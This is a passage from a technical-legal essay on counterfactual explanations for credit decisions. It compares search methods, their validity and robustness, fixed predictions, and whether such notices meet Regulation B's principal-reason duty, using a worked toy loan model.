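The impossibility results concern models that could be almost arbitrarily complex, but credit models are usually more orderly. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that simple methods did better on their tabular datasets because the trained models were quite simple. Lenders can also make their models monotonic, so that the direction of each factor's effect is known in advance. Monotonicity makes Shapley values more useful too. If they are computed against a single reference profile, a value of zero proves that moving that feature to its reference value would not change the applicant's score.

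Requiring a model to be monotonic does not remove all of these limits. The loan model and the version without the interaction are both monotonic, yet they give this applicant the same Shapley values and different answers about utilisation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes a type of neural network with built-in explanations based on groups of features. It proves that attributions to individual features can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas attributions to whole groups can succeed. That supports treating history and utilisation as one reason when they act together. Many credit models are also far from simple, including the ones with hundreds of features in the FinRegLab study.

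A simple model does not help recipients who do not know it is simple. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend adding information about the model's complexity or stability to an explanation. A lender with a monotonic model could add to its notice that lower card utilisation never counts against an applicant. An auditor could check this statement against the model, and the applicant would know that paying off more than the notice suggested could not hurt the application.

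## How counterfactual explanations are computed and why they match the model

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, and anyone who can run the model can test this directly. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year is refused a loan and told that they would have received it with an income of £45,000.

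A counterfactual explanation gives the values of some variables that led the model to return a certain score, and other values that would have led it to return a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values are as close as possible to the original ones.

### Explaining without opening the model

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argue that none of this requires describing the model's internal logic. Some neural networks have more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds about seven items, so a full description would be useless to most people even if the organisation disclosed it. A counterfactual also reveals much less about a proprietary model.

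In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but proposed that people should receive counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part. The CJEU has since recognised a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and in paragraph 62 it suggests a similar form of explanation.

### The objective

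Training a model usually means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. If f is the model, x the original case and y′ the desired output, they look for the changed case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared difference between the model's output and the desired output, and the second is the distance between the changed case and the original. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts, and the search increases λ step by step until the model's output is close enough to the desired output.

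At each step, the search calculates how a small change in each feature would affect the objective, then moves in the direction that improves the objective most. The search can stop at a point that no small change improves, even when a better solution exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore repeat it from random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

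For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values for feature k from that feature's own median. Dividing by it puts features on a common scale. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and 20 percentage points for card utilisation, raising income by £5,000 counts the same as lowering utilisation by 10 points. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, also favours solutions that change only a few features.

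The choice of distance can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT admission test. They searched for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared differences as the distance, the search proposed an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the distance above, it kept the grade averages the same and changed the LSAT scores.

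The counterfactuals for two Black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still have affected a decision when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

A gradient search treats yes/no features as continuous, so it can return fractions. For the loan model, suppose the distance is the sum of the changes in the four factors. The closest solutions lower either history or utilisation from 1 to about 0.08, which rounds to 0. But if the search starts at the applicant's data, it lowers history and utilisation equally and can get stuck with both at 0.75 and delinquency at 0.35. Rounding those values changes only delinquency to 0, and the lender would still refuse the loan. Wachter and colleagues avoid fractions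 by running the search once for each permitted value of a yes/no feature and keeping the closest result.

### What one query establishes

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, write that counterfactuals are "always truthful" about the model because they are its direct outputs. Explanations taken from a surrogate have no such guarantee. To check a counterfactual, the lender runs the changed application through its model once. If the decision changes, the counterfactual is true of the model, however complicated the model or crude the search.

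A counterfactual explanation is faithful in the sense that it gives the model's output for one other input, without approximation. By contrast, a statement that delinquency contributed 3 points has no definite meaning until someone chooses a reference to compare against and a rule for dividing joint effects.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) that counterfactual claims are easier to verify for a computer system than for natural phenomena, because one can change the system's inputs and observe what happens. The result applies only to the system and does not show, for example, that a higher income makes people more likely to repay.

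The search for a counterfactual has to query the system that makes the decision, which may include more than one model. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues note, a lender might accept a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is also high. A change that lowers the probability below some general threshold might then not affect the decision, or a smaller change might be enough to reverse it.

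One query also cannot show that a change is the smallest possible, because that requires ruling out every smaller change. The lender in the loan example could truthfully say that it would have approved the application without the short history, the high utilisation and the delinquency. A single query would confirm this, even though low utilisation alone would have been enough.

The query also does not establish the reason for the refusal. It confirms the second part of the definition by Wachter and colleagues, that different values would have produced a different result, but not the claim in the first part that the result occurred because of the original values. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) accept that the changes their method recommends are not the principal reasons for a prediction.

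### Searching on a surrogate

A counterfactual is not guaranteed to match the real model if the search runs on a surrogate and nobody checks the result on the real model. A developer might use a surrogate because the real model provides no gradients or takes a lot of computation to run. For example, the LIME surrogate with equal weights would approve the loan applicant if the delinquency were removed, but a single query to the real model would show that it still refuses the loan.

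LORE, like LIME, fits a surrogate model near the case being explained. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes LORE's poor results to this approach, because a change that alters the surrogate's prediction may not alter the original model's prediction in the same way.

*FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026), a newer method, has a similar weakness. It trains a neural network to turn refused cases into accepted ones, using a surrogate to judge whether each change works. Once trained, the network produces explanations without running the real model. In a test on credit-card defaults, 84.1% of its counterfactuals changed the real model's decision. A lender that sent them out unchecked would misinform roughly one applicant in six. Checking each one against the real model would prevent this, but the lender would then need another way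 to explain the decisions whose counterfactuals failed.

### The loan applicant's counterfactuals

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features where changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. The second condition excludes unnecessary features.

There are fifteen ways to clear one or more of the loan applicant's four factors, and thirteen of them reverse the refusal. Ten of these include more than is needed. The remaining three are

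- {H}: no short history;
- {U}: no high utilisation;
- {D, Q}: neither a delinquency nor many inquiries.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also provide a search procedure that needs only the model's scores and decisions. It first tries the changes that lower the score most, then adds further features to those that do not reverse the decision. For the loan applicant, it starts with the four single changes. Clearing H or U gives −2.5, so it records each as an explanation. Clearing D gives −1.5, which does not reverse the decision, so it next tries adding a second feature to D. It skips H and U, since each is already an explanation by itself, and tries Q. Clearing D and Q together gives −4.0, which is the third explanation. The search finds all three by scoring six of the sixteen kinds of applicant. With thousands of features, it would have to stop early and might miss some explanations.

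Counterfactual explanations contain information about the decision that an attribution can leave out, even if the Shapley values are calculated for the decision instead of the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare a system that decides "yes" if either of two features is present with one that requires both. When both are present, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 under either system. The counterfactual explanations differ, because reversing the decision requires changing both features in the first system but only one of them in the second.

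A search of this kind still depends on which values it substitutes. A yes/no factor has only one alternative value, but income has many. Fernández-Loría and colleagues often replace a feature with its average, so an explanation might be that the lender refused because income was below average. They suggest that values typical of similar, approved applicants may be more useful to someone who wants to qualify.

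### Choosing among valid changes

All three of the loan applicant's counterfactuals are true, so the lender needs some other basis for choosing among them. If it prefers the fewest changes, {H} and {U} tie with one each. The lender could break the tie by excluding any explanation that requires a longer credit history, since nobody can lengthen theirs at once. That leaves {U}, which needs one change, and {D, Q}, which needs two, so the lender would advise the applicant to lower card utilisation.

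Weighting the changes can have the same effect without excluding any of them. If lengthening the history has a weight of 3 and every other change has a weight of 1, the totals are 3 for {H}, 1 for {U} and 2 for {D, Q}.

More realistic measures of the effort each change takes require a rule for combining them. Suppose the applicant would need 24 months to build a longer credit history and 12 months to pay down the cards, while the delinquency will stop counting in 10 months and the inquiries in 6.

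| Change | Months added together | Months until all changes are complete |
|---|---|---|
| H | 24 | 24 |
| U | 12 | 12 |
| D and Q | 16 | 10 |

Adding the months gives {U} the lowest total. But the delinquency and the inquiries would expire at the same time, so the applicant could also qualify in 10 months by waiting.

Ustun and colleagues base the cost of a change on how far it would move someone within the population, such as from the 50th to the 60th percentile of income. To list options for an applicant, they add up the costs of the changes, which are higher for people already near the top. To measure how hard it is to qualify, they use the largest single shift. A result of 0.25 then means that nobody in the applicant's position could qualify without moving at least one feature by 25 percentiles.

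### The main search methods

The methods differ in what they need to know about the model and in what they guarantee.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | A model with gradients, a target and a distance | Nothing until someone checks the result | A separate search for each applicant, from several starting points |
| Integer programming | The model's formula, the permitted changes and their costs | The cheapest permitted change, or proof that none exists | Very fast for linear models, harder for complex ones |
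| DiCE | A model with gradients and the number of counterfactuals wanted | Nothing until someone checks the results | Up to 5,000 steps per set of counterfactuals |
| FACE | Past cases, the model's outputs for them, and rules for permitted changes | An approved past case that the applicant can reach through similar cases, if there is one | Grows quickly with the number of past cases |

**Integer programming** handles problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Ustun and colleagues use it to find recourse, meaning changes that a person can actually make. For a person x, they look for the easiest permitted action a such that the model approves x + a. The list of permitted actions can exclude changes to age, for example, or allow education to increase but not decrease. For each feature, the program selects one option from a grid of possible changes.

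They designed the method for linear models, but one extra variable is enough to represent the interaction in the loan model. If Z stands for the product HU, the problem is to minimise the total cost of the cleared factors subject to

4Z + 3D + 2.5Q ≤ 5.803 and Z ≥ H + U − 1

with every variable equal to 0 or 1. The first condition keeps the score at or below the threshold. The second forces Z to be 1 when history and utilisation both apply. Adding the condition H = 1 tells the program that the applicant cannot lengthen the history, and with equal costs it then selects utilisation.

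In the experiments by Ustun and colleagues, the solver took less than 0.1 seconds to find the easiest change that would alter the model's decision, or to prove that none existed. A gradient search cannot provide this proof, because failing to find a change does not show that none exists. Replacing a complex model with a local linear one would also lose the proof.

Repeating the search produces several options, each changing a different combination of features. For example, one person refused by a model trained on 30,000 credit-card customers could have qualified if their most recent payment had been $790 instead of nothing. A payment of $515 would have been enough if they had also had one more month with a zero balance.

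Lenders can use the same program to test a model before adopting it. On the credit-card data, Ustun and colleagues tried versions of a logistic regression with different penalties for using many features. The versions were about equally accurate, but stronger penalties left some people with no way to qualify. This happened because of a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

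The difficulty of finding the smallest change varies among more complex models. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* describes exact methods for tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) and for neural networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that the computation can be hard for deep networks and large tree ensembles.

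Recent work has made it practical to find the smallest change, and prove that it is the smallest, for many tree ensembles. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so the model treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds identically. A search can therefore choose among a limited number of intervals without losing accuracy. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine et al., 2026) applied this idea to ensembles of 100 trees. On a credit-card dataset, the method took a median of about 3 seconds to find the smallest change and prove it. The paper cites earlier experiments in which approximate searches returned changes more than ten times as large as necessary. An applicant given such an explanation might repay $10,000 when $1,000 would have been enough, even though the explanation was true.

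The smallest change is not always realistic. On the same credit-card data, a tool for detecting unusual cases accepted only 70% of the smallest counterfactuals. When Khouna and colleagues required every result to pass this test, the median computation time rose to about 13 seconds.

**Diverse sets.** Someone who cannot make one change may be able to make another. Mothilal and colleagues therefore designed DiCE to find several counterfactuals at once. It extends the objective of Wachter and colleagues with a reward for counterfactuals that differ from each other. The reward is the determinant of a table whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair. For two counterfactuals, it equals

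1 − 1/(1 + distance)²

which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. If distance is the number of factors on which two profiles differ, the reward is 0.89 for {H} with {U} and 0.94 for {U} with {D, Q}. The second pair offers the applicant more varied options but requires more changes in total, and the user sets how much each consideration counts.

DiCE also replaces the squared gap in the original objective with a penalty that falls to zero once the score has passed the threshold by a fixed margin. An applicant only needs to get past the threshold, so trying to match a particular output can lead to unnecessarily large changes. The margin can also favour larger changes. Clearing utilisation takes the loan applicant only 0.3 points past the threshold, so a search that required a margin of 1 point might add a second change. In a final step, DiCE undoes small changes in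 continuous features as long as the decision stays favourable.

In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue that the closest counterfactual may resemble no real person or may be impossible for the applicant to reach. Their method links similar past cases into a network, leaving out links that would require an impossible change, such as becoming younger. It then finds the shortest path from the applicant to a case that the model accepts with enough confidence and that has enough similar cases around it. Steps through areas with few past cases count as longer.

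Each destination is a case the model already accepts, so a result from FACE is valid as long as the model has not changed since it scored the cases. But the method can miss simple changes. If no past applicant had low utilisation together with a short history, a delinquency and many inquiries, FACE could not recommend lowering utilisation alone, even though that would reverse the refusal. It may also find no route. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested it only on artificial data and images of handwritten digits.

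Large datasets are a further problem. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* reports that one implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases. Ten times as many past customers would require a hundred times as much memory, so the paper's experiments used only a sample of the data.

### Validity in recent benchmarks

Researchers call a counterfactual valid if the model gives it the desired decision. A method's validity rate is the share of cases for which it finds a valid counterfactual. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi compared seven methods on six datasets, two of which concern lending. For each dataset, they used every method to explain the same 1,000 unfavourable predictions by the same neural network.

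| Method | How it searches | Credit-card default | Lending Club loans | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Gradients, numerical features only | 96.1% | 83.0% | 86.3% |
| DiCE | Gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| REVISE | Gradients in a compressed version of the data | 22.1% | 78.3% | 71.7% |
| CCHVAE | Widening search in a compressed version of the data | 90.1% | 84.2% | 90.0% |
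| TABCF | Gradients in a compressed version of the data | 99.9% | 100% | 92.6% |
| DiCoFlex | Generates up to 100 candidates and selects valid ones | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FlowCF | Learned changes, no queries to the model | 84.1% | 97.0% | 93.9% |

If a lender checks every counterfactual, it can reject the invalid ones and keep searching, so a low rate means that the method often fails to produce an explanation, not that applicants receive false ones. If nobody checks, a low rate also means that the explanations are often wrong.

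*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports broadly similar results from a larger benchmark of 14 methods and 18 datasets. Most methods that explain individual decisions achieved perfect validity on the classification datasets it presents. CADEX did only moderately well on data that mixed numbers with categories, and the results of Artelt and Hammer's method varied widely. Average computing times ranged from under a second for Wachter and colleagues' method to over 470 seconds for the slowest.

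Some methods give the same advice to many people, which a lender might find convenient for standard letters. One of these, AReS, looks for fixed changes that would work across a whole population. In a test on census data about income, its advice was valid for only 17% of people.

Explanations can be perfectly valid but too long to use. On the credit-card data, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi found that DiCE changed an average of 90% of the 14 numerical features, compared with 21% for FlowCF. Furman and colleagues found that DiCE changed the fewest features of the methods they compared, but they counted numerical and categorical features together, and DiCE changes few categorical ones. A lender that wanted short notices would need to test both validity and length on its own model.

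## Where counterfactual explanations fall short of the requirement

A valid counterfactual is true of the model, but it may still not be a lawful or useful explanation. Lenders in the United States must give every principal reason for a decision, and a counterfactual may mention only one of several. The changes it suggests may also no longer work by the time the applicant has made them, and some applicants cannot make any change that would help.

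### Choosing among true explanations

The loan applicant has three counterfactuals without unnecessary changes, and people in a commonly used credit dataset have more than 100 each. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that picking one requires subjective choices, and that the result is useful only under four assumptions:

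- changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do;
- the spread of values in the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale;
- the features matter only for this decision, not for the rest of the person's life;
- the model is stable over time and monotonic, and has only two possible outcomes.

Each assumption can fail. Someone who changes jobs to raise their income also resets their length of employment, so the lender may refuse them again. Someone who stays in their job until they get a raise improves both features, so they may need a smaller raise than the explanation stated. The scale used to compare features can also differ between lenders. A year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes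 are to make. Lenders also set interest rates, so a change that secures a loan at a high rate may not secure one at a low rate.

Barocas and colleagues point out that tailoring the advice to each applicant would invade applicants' privacy, because the lender would need to know about their health, family and plans. The lender could instead offer many counterfactuals and let the applicant choose, but this would reveal more of its model. In practice the lender is likely to keep much of the control over which counterfactuals applicants see, and it could use that control to steer them towards more profitable loans.

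The best counterfactual also depends on whether the applicant wants to qualify next time or to overturn this decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as having enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation. Suppose the credit bureau has overlooked the loan applicant's oldest account, so the credit history wrongly appears short. A lender that assumes nobody can quickly lengthen their history will recommend lower card utilisation. The applicant might spend a year paying down the cards when correcting the file would have been enough.

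Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. One query about the credit history would show this applicant that the error was decisive. The limit protects the lender, since sixteen queries would reveal every decision the loan model can make.

### A notice that names only utilisation

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactuals and principal reasons serve different goals. A counterfactual identifies the easiest way to cross the threshold, while the CFPB's example methods identify the largest shortfalls, which the applicant may be unable to fix. A search for easy changes could therefore hide a decisive factor that the applicant cannot change, such as race.

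Suppose the lender in the loan example sends a notice that lists only high card utilisation. The model did score this factor, so the notice contains no invented reason. Whether it leaves out a principal reason depends on what makes a reason "principal":

- If it is a factor whose absence would have reversed the refusal, a short history qualifies as much as high utilisation does.
- If it is a factor with a large Shapley value relative to someone with no adverse factors, history ties with utilisation, and delinquency and inquiries rank above both.
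- If the lender uses the CFPB's first example method, history and utilisation come first as a pair.

On each of these readings, the notice omits one or more factors that belong in it at least as much as those it lists. The lender left out history because the applicant cannot change it soon, a reason unrelated to how the model reached its decision.

The lender could defend the notice by taking as its reference the closest approved profile within the applicant's reach, as the Wells Fargo procedure allows. Utilisation would then get all 4 points. Regulation B does not prescribe a method, and a court might accept this one. But this reference rules out in advance every reason the applicant cannot change, and the official comments make no exception for such reasons. The notice therefore probably breaches the duty, even though the counterfactual behind it is true.

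The lender could instead list every factor that appears in any of the three counterfactuals, which for this applicant means all four factors. If an applicant had over 100 counterfactuals, the list could be far too long for a notice.

### Unrealistic inputs and quirks of the boundary

A model returns an answer even for inputs unlike its training data. It may therefore approve a small pocket of cases without support from the data, and a search for the nearest approved case may end up there. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case and the model's decision stays the same along that path.

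To look for unjustified counterfactuals, they sampled many points around each case and grouped neighbouring points that received the other classification. They then widened the search to check whether each group connected to a suitable training case. Across five combinations of data and model, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, with the highest figure for data on reoffending.

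The practical risk was smaller. Laugel and colleagues ran three search methods on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals they returned were justified. The lowest rate, 63%, came from a small dataset of flower measurements. The risk also depends on the type of model, since a logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals.

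An unjustified counterfactual still describes the model accurately, and a developer would want to know about it. But an applicant may not land exactly on the recommended value. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found a credit model that refused someone with 99% card utilisation but would have approved them below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%. A lender could truthfully recommend 66%, but an applicant who paid off more and reached 55% would be refused again. The same model would approve another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, only if that income fell by at least 581.

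A lender can prevent such reversals by making its model monotonic. It can also state the conditions under which its advice holds, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes. In one of the paper's sample cards, an applicant was refused for lack of savings, and the advice to save holds as long as the savings stay above 100 Deutschmarks and the applicant does not open a checking account. Without the card, few people would guess that opening an account could invalidate the advice. Günther and colleagues found that a counterfactual from a complex model, given alone, may imply nothing about nearby cases, and stating such conditions also addresses this problem.

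### A stricter definition of faithfulness

Every valid counterfactual matches the model's output, so checking for that match cannot show which of several counterfactuals is best. For example, in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to turn an image of a handwritten nine into one that a digit-recognition model classifies as a seven. The model classified all three results as sevens with high confidence, although one was almost indistinguishable from the original nine and another looked much more like a real seven.

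The realistic image came from REVISE, which uses a separate model to learn what real data look like. Altmeyer and colleagues object that its explanations then depend partly on that second model. They propose that a faithful counterfactual should be consistent with what the explained model itself has learned about the desired class. Formally, if θ stands for the model's parameters and y⁺ for the desired class, the counterfactual x′ should be a typical draw from

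p_θ(x | y⁺)

A plausible counterfactual, by contrast, should be typical of the real cases in that class.

To estimate what the model has learned, they start from a random input and repeatedly adjust it, with some noise, in the direction that increases the model's support for the desired class. They measure unfaithfulness as the average distance from the counterfactual to many inputs produced this way, and implausibility as its average distance to real cases in the class.

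Their search method, ECCCo, minimises

L(x′) + λ₁·cost(x′) + λ₂·E(x′) + λ₃·Ω(x′)

L penalises a result outside the desired class, and the cost term measures the size of the changes. E, the energy, is low where the model strongly supports the desired class. Ω is high where the model is uncertain, meaning it cannot rule out other classes at a chosen error rate. The weights λ set how much each term counts.

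The table shows results on California housing data for two kinds of neural network, one ordinary and one also trained to generate realistic data. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches for counterfactuals in a simplified form of the data. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | Ordinary network: unfaithfulness | Ordinary network: implausibility | Generative network: unfaithfulness | Generative network: implausibility |
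|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary network, ECCCo gave the most faithful counterfactuals by this measure and the least plausible ones. Altmeyer and colleagues see the implausibility as a strength, because people can tell from it that the model has learned something odd. For the generative network, ECCCo did well on both measures. The comparison somewhat favours ECCCo, since its energy term and the measure of unfaithfulness both depend on the model's support for the desired class. The measure also requires gradients, so it does not work for decision trees.

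ECCCo generally requires larger changes than the method of Wachter and colleagues, and the loan model shows why. The model's energy for approval is the score s. Suppose each cleared factor adds 1 to the objective, the energy has a weight of 0.5, and the other two terms are left out. Clearing utilisation alone gives 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. Clearing utilisation, delinquency and inquiries gives 3 − 4 = −1, which is lower, so the search selects it. The result is more typical of the applicants this model approves, but it recommends three changes when one would be enough.

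This definition is useful for judging whether a model has learned sensible patterns. It is less relevant to a refusal notice, which has to explain why the model refused this applicant rather than describe the model's ideal borrower.

### Advice that fails after retraining

Lenders regularly retrain their models, and an applicant may need months to act on a counterfactual. Lowering utilisation brings the loan applicant's score to −2.5, only 0.3 points past the threshold. If retraining raised the effect of a delinquency from 3 points to 3.4, the same change would give a score of −2.1, or a default probability of 10.9%, and the lender would refuse again. Clearing the delinquency and the inquiries instead would give −4 under either model.

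Very small changes in training can invalidate counterfactuals for neural networks. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) computed counterfactuals for one network, then trained 100 more with either one record removed or a different random seed. They tested three methods that look for the smallest input change that would alter the network's decision. On German credit data, 28% to 41% of the counterfactuals failed when one record was removed, and 56% to 61% failed with a new seed. On credit-card data from Taiwan, 24% to 78% failed with a new seed.

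*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested more methods against eight kinds of model change, including new training data, some wrong labels and a different network design. The table covers two of the paper's four datasets, one from consumer credit (HELOC) and one from medicine, and shows the average share of counterfactuals that still worked after the model changed. Distance is the average change per feature, scaled by the feature's typical spread.

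| Method | HELOC: still valid | HELOC: distance | Breast cancer: still valid | Breast cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 0.69 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% | 1.55 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% | 1.57 |
| RobX | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |

Almost half of the Wachter counterfactuals on HELOC failed, although none of the eight kinds of change altered more than 5% of the model's ordinary predictions on average. A search for the smallest change to the input stops just past the decision boundary, where a slight shift can reverse the result.

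Robust methods look for counterfactuals that are more likely to remain valid when the model changes, but some are robust only to the kinds of change they were designed for. APΔS allows for small random changes to a network's parameters. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after the network was retrained from a new random starting point. RobX moves the counterfactual to a point where small changes in the input hardly affect the model's output, and it was the most robust method throughout. On HELOC, however, its recommended changes were more than twice as large as those of the Wachter method.

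Moving a counterfactual further past the decision boundary does not always prevent it from failing. Black and colleagues prove that in a neural network, moving a case away from one part of the boundary can bring it closer to another part. In their experiments, the size of the change explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates. Their own method searches for points where the model is confident and its output changes slowly. On the German data, it cut one method's failure rate under a new seed from 56% to 7%, but increased the average distance from 1.33 to 3.40.

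A related problem is that a lender may have a choice of many models of about equal accuracy. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for counterfactuals that work for all of them.

Lenders could also solve the problem without recommending larger changes. Barocas and colleagues mention a proposal by Wachter and colleagues to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) suggests adding the counterfactuals a lender has issued to its training data, so that the new model learns to approve applicants who match them. But the model would then be learning from applicants who do not exist yet, whose repayment nobody has observed.

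Retraining does not make the original explanation unfaithful, because it was true of the model that made the decision. A lender that sends a counterfactual only to explain a past refusal could reasonably say nothing more, but a lender that presents it as advice should at least disclose how long the advice will remain valid.

### Applicants with no way to qualify

Researchers call a refusal a fixed prediction when no permitted change would reverse it. For example, a model might refuse anyone over 60 who has applied before, and an applicant can change neither fact. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for detecting such cases. For each person, the method lists every combination of features the person could reach, then runs the model on all of them. If the model refuses every one, the prediction is fixed. The method works for any model, but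 only if the features take a limited number of values.

The analysis excluded only changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger or lengthening an account history without getting older. The table shows the share of refused applicants whose predictions could not be altered by any of the allowed changes.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
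| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These figures are minimums, because real applicants face further obstacles. They also vary between models of similar accuracy. On HELOC, a lender could have spared many applicants a fixed prediction by choosing the XGBoost model over the random forest. But Cheon and colleagues report a figure of 53.1% for an XGBoost model on the same data, so a lender has to test its own model rather than rely on the model type.

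Ordinary search methods can hide the problem. For the XGBoost model on HELOC, DiCE recommended impossible changes to 42.1% of refused applicants. For another 21.1%, it found no change even though one existed. When Kothari and colleagues tested the logistic regression with a search method that enforced only simple rules, about 99% of applicants appeared to have a way to qualify.

Everyone the loan model refuses can qualify by lowering their card utilisation. Lenders with more complex models could check them for fixed predictions, which applicants cannot change, before putting the models into use. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) presents a method for searching for ranges of feature values in which nobody can qualify, including combinations that do not appear in the lender's data. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes training a model so that its counterfactuals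 are more realistic and achievable.

### Notices that name nothing the applicant can use

Even applicants who could qualify may not learn how from their notice. Cheon and colleagues define a feature's responsiveness score as the probability that a random permitted change to that feature would lead to approval:

μⱼ = Pr(approval | a permitted change to feature j alone)

In their example, an applicant has three loans, and the model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible reductions would lead to approval, so the score is 2/3.

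They used this score to test notices that list the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME values. The table shows results for logistic regression models.

| Dataset | Refused applicants who could qualify by changing one feature | SHAP notices with no responsive feature | LIME notices with no responsive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 100% | 91.7% |
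| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 46.8% | 65.5% |

The attribution methods caused only some of these failures. On HELOC, 59% of refused applicants had no responsive feature to name, either because their prediction was fixed or because changing it required changing several features together. SHAP named a responsive feature for 22.7% of refused applicants, a little over half of those who had one, and LIME did so for 7.3%, less than a fifth of those who had one. Removing unchangeable features from the SHAP notices helped only slightly, and 70.3% of the notices still named no responsive feature.

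In the loan model, delinquency and inquiries each score zero, which usefully shows that a notice listing only these two contains no responsive feature. The scores' main weakness is that they miss combinations of changes, and here clearing both would secure the loan. Cheon and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest warning applicants who need to make several changes at once.

If the lender treats credit history as unchangeable, utilisation is the only responsive feature, and responsiveness scores would produce the one-item notice that probably breaches Regulation B. Cheon and colleagues also suggest withholding explanations from people with fixed predictions, because any listed feature could mislead them. An American lender cannot do this, since it must give reasons for every refusal, but it could add that no change the applicant can make would currently lead to approval.

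### Combining counterfactuals with attributions

Some recent methods use a counterfactual as the reference for an attribution. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the change in output between a case and its counterfactual among the changed features and their interactions. It splits each interaction according to how the model behaves between the two cases, rather than equally. This shows how much each part of a recommended change contributes, but it attributes nothing to features that the counterfactual leaves unchanged. If only utilisation changes, for example, the whole difference is attributed to utilisation.

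Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by averaging over several approved applicants, each of whom serves as a counterfactual. In the loan example, the three kinds of applicant who barely pass all have this applicant's delinquency and inquiries. One kind also has the short history, another has the high utilisation instead, and the third has neither. If the three kinds are weighted equally, the average Shapley values are 2 each for history and utilisation and 0 for the rest. The notice therefore lists both decisive factors, including the one the applicant cannot change.

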